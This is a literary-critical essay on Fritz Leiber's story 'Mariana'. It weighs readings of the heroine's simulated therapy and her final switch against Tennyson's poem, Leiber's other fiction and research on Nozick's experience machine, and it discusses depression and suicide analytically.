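If the hospital exists, its treatment is hard to make sense of. The voice calls it wish-fulfilment therapy, yet it has given a depressed woman a lonely house, trees she hates, a husband who frightens her and, if the last switch would kill her, a way to die.

Thomas Anderson, who writes the blog Schlock Value, asks who would wish for a life "with no purpose in life and an abusive husband". He guesses that the therapy lets Mariana wallow in the misery she thinks she deserves. Anderson has depression himself, though without suicidal tendencies, and struggles to connect his experience with hers. He also wonders why the hospital bothered with the charade if it was willing to let her die.

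mporcius asks why the therapy doesn't simulate a comfortable life with a loving husband, and suggests that the dull one may be there to shock her into wanting real treatment. The reviewer doesn't put much weight on this, and suspects that Leiber cared more about blowing the reader's mind than about an airtight plot. SF Magazines, which objects only to the suicide, doesn't try to explain it from inside the story. The review just allows that the "surreal, dream-like logic" may work for some readers.

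The voice gives the shock theory some support by asking whether Mariana will "now" recognise her depression, as if the experience should have brought her to that point. DOCTOR also comes before MARIANA, so a patient working down the column is offered help before she can harm herself. But the voice tells her she has interrupted the therapy. If the therapy were meant to make her accept a doctor, reaching DOCTOR would be a success, and the voice would have no reason to offer to send her back.

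Anderson's theory has a precedent in Freud, who argued that dreams fulfil wishes and explained some unpleasant dreams as fulfilling a wish for punishment. Mariana could have such a wish, but Leiber gives no sign that she feels guilty. She privately thinks that Jonathan is often wrong and never admits it. If she saw him as a punishment she deserved, she would probably be less critical of him.

The therapy may instead fulfil a depressed person's wish for everything to stop. In that case the disappearances, rather than the villa, fulfil the wish. This would explain why the doctor counts as an interruption. It would also explain what the voice means by the therapy's "ultimate conclusion", since once the sky has gone there is little left to remove except the patient.

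But Mariana doesn't want most of these things to go. She means to put even the trees back, and she loses the house by accident. One could reply that the wish is unconscious and that she didn't really lose the house by accident, but then almost anything she did would count as evidence. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that somebody can want everything to be over without wanting each loss along the way. That claim fits the voice's words better than the other theories do, and it fits Mariana's relief at the end.

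### Tennyson's Mariana

The best outside evidence for this reading is Tennyson's poem "Mariana" (1830), whose heroine lives alone in a decaying farmhouse, waiting for a man who doesn't come. Each of the seven stanzas ends with her wish to be dead.

Tennyson took Mariana from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo breaks off his engagement to her after her dowry is lost in the shipwreck that kills her brother, and she retreats to a house with a moat. Five years later a trick brings Angelo back to her, and they marry. Tennyson's poem covers only her waiting. In the last stanza "He cometh not" becomes "He will not come", and she appeals to God.

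Leiber doesn't mention Tennyson's poem in his afterword, so the evidence that he drew on it has to come from the two texts. mporcius, who reread the poem before reviewing the story, thinks Leiber mainly wanted to explore its themes. The resemblance goes beyond the name. Leiber's Mariana spends an afternoon on the front steps watching an empty road for Jonathan's car. Tennyson's Mariana lives beside a solitary poplar, and for leagues around no other tree breaks "The level waste, the rounding gray". When the pines disappear, Leiber's Mariana sees much the same view, except that hers is of rock.

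Both women also suffer from their trees. The poplar's shadow falls across the bed of Tennyson's Mariana when the moon is low, and its noise in the wind helps confuse her senses. She also can't bear to look at the sky in the morning or evening. Leiber's Mariana gets rid of her trees and her sky, but is no happier after losing either.

Leiber also reverses other details of Tennyson's poem. The rusting, mouse-filled house becomes one with robot maids that looks sound until it bubbles away in seconds. Tennyson's lone tree stands out against the waste, but Leiber's pines hide the waste from view. The biggest reversal is that Tennyson's Mariana is miserable because the man stays away, whereas Jonathan comes home every evening and his wife spends the afternoon afraid of how angry he will be.

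Tennyson's Mariana can only describe her situation, while Leiber's has the means to act on hers. Leiber's Mariana never says that she wants to die, and the only hint of it is her relief at reading her own name. If Leiber had the poem in mind, he probably meant that relief as the equivalent of its refrain. But he changed so much else that we can't infer from the poem what the switch does.

### Jonathan and other husbands

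Jonathan routinely insults Mariana. When she asks whether the pines are solid, he tells her she would know if she ever went outdoors. She won't get into a car with him, partly because he always drives at top speed.

Anderson isn't sure whether Leiber meant this as an aspirational marriage. That seems very unlikely, because Leiber shows Mariana's low opinion of Jonathan and has him attack her. Apart from the robots, their life resembles that of a 1950s suburban couple, with martinis, a long commute and a wife alone all day. Jonathan wears a grey flannel suit, which Sloan Wilson's 1955 novel *The Man in the Gray Flannel Suit* had made a familiar sign of the American office worker.

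Leiber had written about a similar couple in "The Moon Is Green", which *Galaxy* published in April 1952. After a nuclear war, Effie lives with her husband, Hank, in a house shielded with lead against radioactive dust. Hank berates her for opening the shutters to look at the moon. She is pregnant, which pleases him largely because it helps his career. A stranger called Patrick comes to the window and tells her that mutations outside have produced a new Eden. Hank's Geiger counter shows that Patrick is dangerously radioactive, and Patrick admits that Eden is a story he uses to seduce women. Effie loses her mind, jumps out the window and runs off into the dust.

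Both wives are shut in with a bully, and both prefer a way out that may kill them. But Hank is right about the danger outside, while Jonathan is wrong about his own house. Unlike Mariana, Effie also has somewhere she hopes to go, at least until Patrick confesses.

Critics have written about Leiber's female characters, but little about Mariana. *Sister Picture of Dorian Grey* (Byfield, 1991) examines the image of the female in Leiber's novel *Conjure Wife*. Byfield argued elsewhere that Leiber disliked the female stereotypes he found in Robert Graves in 1949 and began writing stories, such as "The Moon Is Green", in which a male-dominated society, rather than their nature, makes women irrational. *Graham Sleight's Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Sleight, 2011) traces "The Girl with the Hungry Eyes" (1949) to the growing use of women's images as commodities.

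The scholarship is thin. Schweitzer (2009), in *Fritz Leiber, Critical Essays*, called a collection of essays on Leiber a step in the right direction but noted that only one contributor seemed to be a genuine literary academic.

Leiber recalled being angry with the crime writer Mickey Spillane for bringing "self-satisfied violence and loveless sex and anti-feminism" into detective fiction. He was explaining a different story, "The Night He Cried", but his anger makes it harder to believe that he approved of Jonathan.

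It is unclear whether Leiber was criticising such marriages in "Mariana". mporcius says the story "starts out seeming like a feminist story" but becomes one about dream therapy, and the change weakens the criticism. Until the hospital, Mariana has good reasons to be unhappy. Then the voice gives her unhappiness a medical name and doesn't mention Jonathan, who may never have existed. A reader could take this as a satire on doctors who tell unhappy wives that they are ill, but Leiber doesn't develop the idea. He seems to have disliked the marriage but also to have needed it for the plot, since Mariana would have had little reason to touch the third switch without Jonathan's attack.

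### Silence as consent

The voice takes Mariana's silence as agreement to see the doctor, which is a poor standard of consent. Doctors may have to treat an unconscious patient without asking, but Mariana is awake and has had only a few seconds to take in the news that her life was a treatment. Still, the hospital lets her reverse this assumed agreement by canceling the doctor with a switch.

The condition attached to the offer is more troubling. She can have help if she recognises her depression, but a severely depressed person may be unable to see her despair as an illness, so the patients who most need help may be the least able to ask for it.

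Leiber makes her refusal look more like a symptom than a decision. Her terror of the doctor is "inexplicable" both times, and the second time it comes with "compulsive intensity". Anderson suggests a more rational fear, that a mentally ill woman of Leiber's time had good reason to expect bad treatment. In 1960 the first antidepressants had been available in the United States for only a few years, and psychiatrists relied heavily on electric shocks. Mariana gives no sign of having thought about this, but it might have helped the first readers understand her terror.

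A commenter on Anderson's review is more suspicious of the hospital, and suggests that the simulation is brainwashing and that "depression" is just the hospital's word for refusing to accept it. That would explain the misery of the villa, but it is harder to reconcile with the hospital letting her leave again without an argument.

### Staying in the machine

Fourteen years after "Mariana", the philosopher Robert Nozick described the same kind of choice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an experience machine that gives people any experiences they want while their bodies float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. You could seem to write a great novel or make a friend without knowing that it wasn't happening. Nozick expected most people to refuse to use the machine, and thought this showed that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. If so,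 hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself, is false.

Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Mariana's case is nearly the reverse of his, because the machine has given her very little pleasure and going back to it may lead to literal suicide. He also wanted readers to think about an average life, not a terrible one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that it seems reasonable for somebody with chronic depression or pain to want to plug in. This might explain why a patient would agree to a pleasant simulation, but not why she would return to a freezing plain.

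Felipe De Brigard's 2010 study comes closer to Mariana's situation, because she is already inside the simulation when she has to choose. He asked undergraduates with no background in philosophy to imagine that a visitor comes to the door and tells them they have been living in an experience machine because of a mix-up. In the wording quoted in McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022), the visitor apologises, explains that someone else was supposed to be connected, and lets them either go back to their real lives or stay and have the memory of the conversation erased.

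De Brigard varied what the students learned about their real lives. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, some were told nothing, some that they were really in a maximum security prison, and some that they were multi-millionaire artists in Monaco. Only half of the last group wanted to leave. De Brigard concluded that people tend to prefer the life they are used to, whether or not it is virtual. Psychologists call an irrational preference of this kind status quo bias. De Brigard's *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) also mentions risk aversion as a possible influence, and compares the case with virtual environments such as Second Life, where some users find meaning.

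The study has several weaknesses, including its small sample. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, reports that only 24 people answered the prison version and three of them chose to leave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in discussing status quo bias, gives this 13 per cent as the share who would unplug, without mentioning the prison. The omission makes the finding sound much more dramatic than it is, since most people would want to avoid prison anyway.

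Weijers also summarises criticisms by a philosopher named Smith, who thought the samples were too small and the procedure was described too vaguely. Smith added that De Brigard and Nozick treat the loss of relationships differently, which may make the bias look larger than it is. Weijers accepts much of this but thinks some status quo bias remains.

Another difficulty is that De Brigard's version keeps the bias, with the machine as the new status quo. Weijers therefore asked about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the example so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

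| Whose life, and what the choice is | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Your own, from outside the machine (Weijers, testing Nozick's version) | 84% |
| Your own, from inside, knowing nothing about reality (De Brigard) | 54% |
| Your own, from inside, with prison outside (De Brigard) | 13% |
| Your own, from inside, with wealth in Monaco outside (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Boris's, with a happier life in the machine (Weijers) | About 45% |
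| Boris's, with equal happiness either way (Rowland) | 90% |

Rowland infers that many people value both pleasure and reality, and will give up reality if the difference in pleasure is large enough. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that he didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland anticipated this, and reports that only one of the 73 people who chose reality gave an explanation suggesting they would have picked that answer. His result is therefore decent evidence that people care about reality, but not that they care about it more than anything else.

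None of these explanations fits Mariana very well, because she goes back out of terror. She isn't choosing pleasure, since she returns to cold and darkness. She isn't clinging to her old life either, because she has already lost the house, the husband and the sky. As far as she can see, reality consists of a clean bed and an offer of help, which ought to be better than a bare rock.

Her illness is the most important difference. The philosophers want considered judgments about what makes a life good, and a frightened patient who has just woken up can't give one. Smith argued that survey respondents can't fully adopt the state of mind of someone who really faces the choice. That seems especially true here, since they would have to imagine her depression as well as her circumstances. We can learn little about the value of reality from her refusal, and we can't conclude from it that she would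 refuse again if she were well.

### The last switch

Most readers will probably assume that MARIANA would kill her, and both her relief and the Tennyson poem support them.

The last switch might be less final than Mariana thinks. If the real patient is lying in a hospital bed, it might only remove her from the simulation, and the therapy might end with an imaginary death that she survives. This is the best reply to SF Magazines' objection, because the hospital wouldn't then be letting a patient kill herself. The treatment would still be alarming, and Mariana has no way of knowing that it is safe.

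The ending can also be read hopefully: the switch is off, as DOCTOR was, and turning it on would restore her to herself. Leiber doesn't rule this out, but he gives no reason to believe it, and it would be strange for her to feel such relief at the prospect of recovery just after fleeing from the doctor.

Anderson wonders whether Leiber was putting his own despair into the story, but found no record that Leiber had depression and declines to diagnose him. The personal troubles Anderson did find date from the late 1960s, well after "Mariana". He says depression makes people falsely believe that they are a burden and "better off gone". If Mariana's depression is misleading her in this way, her relief is no better a guide to what she should do than her terror was.

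Leiber never says that DOCTOR has stopped working, so Mariana may still be able to go back for help.
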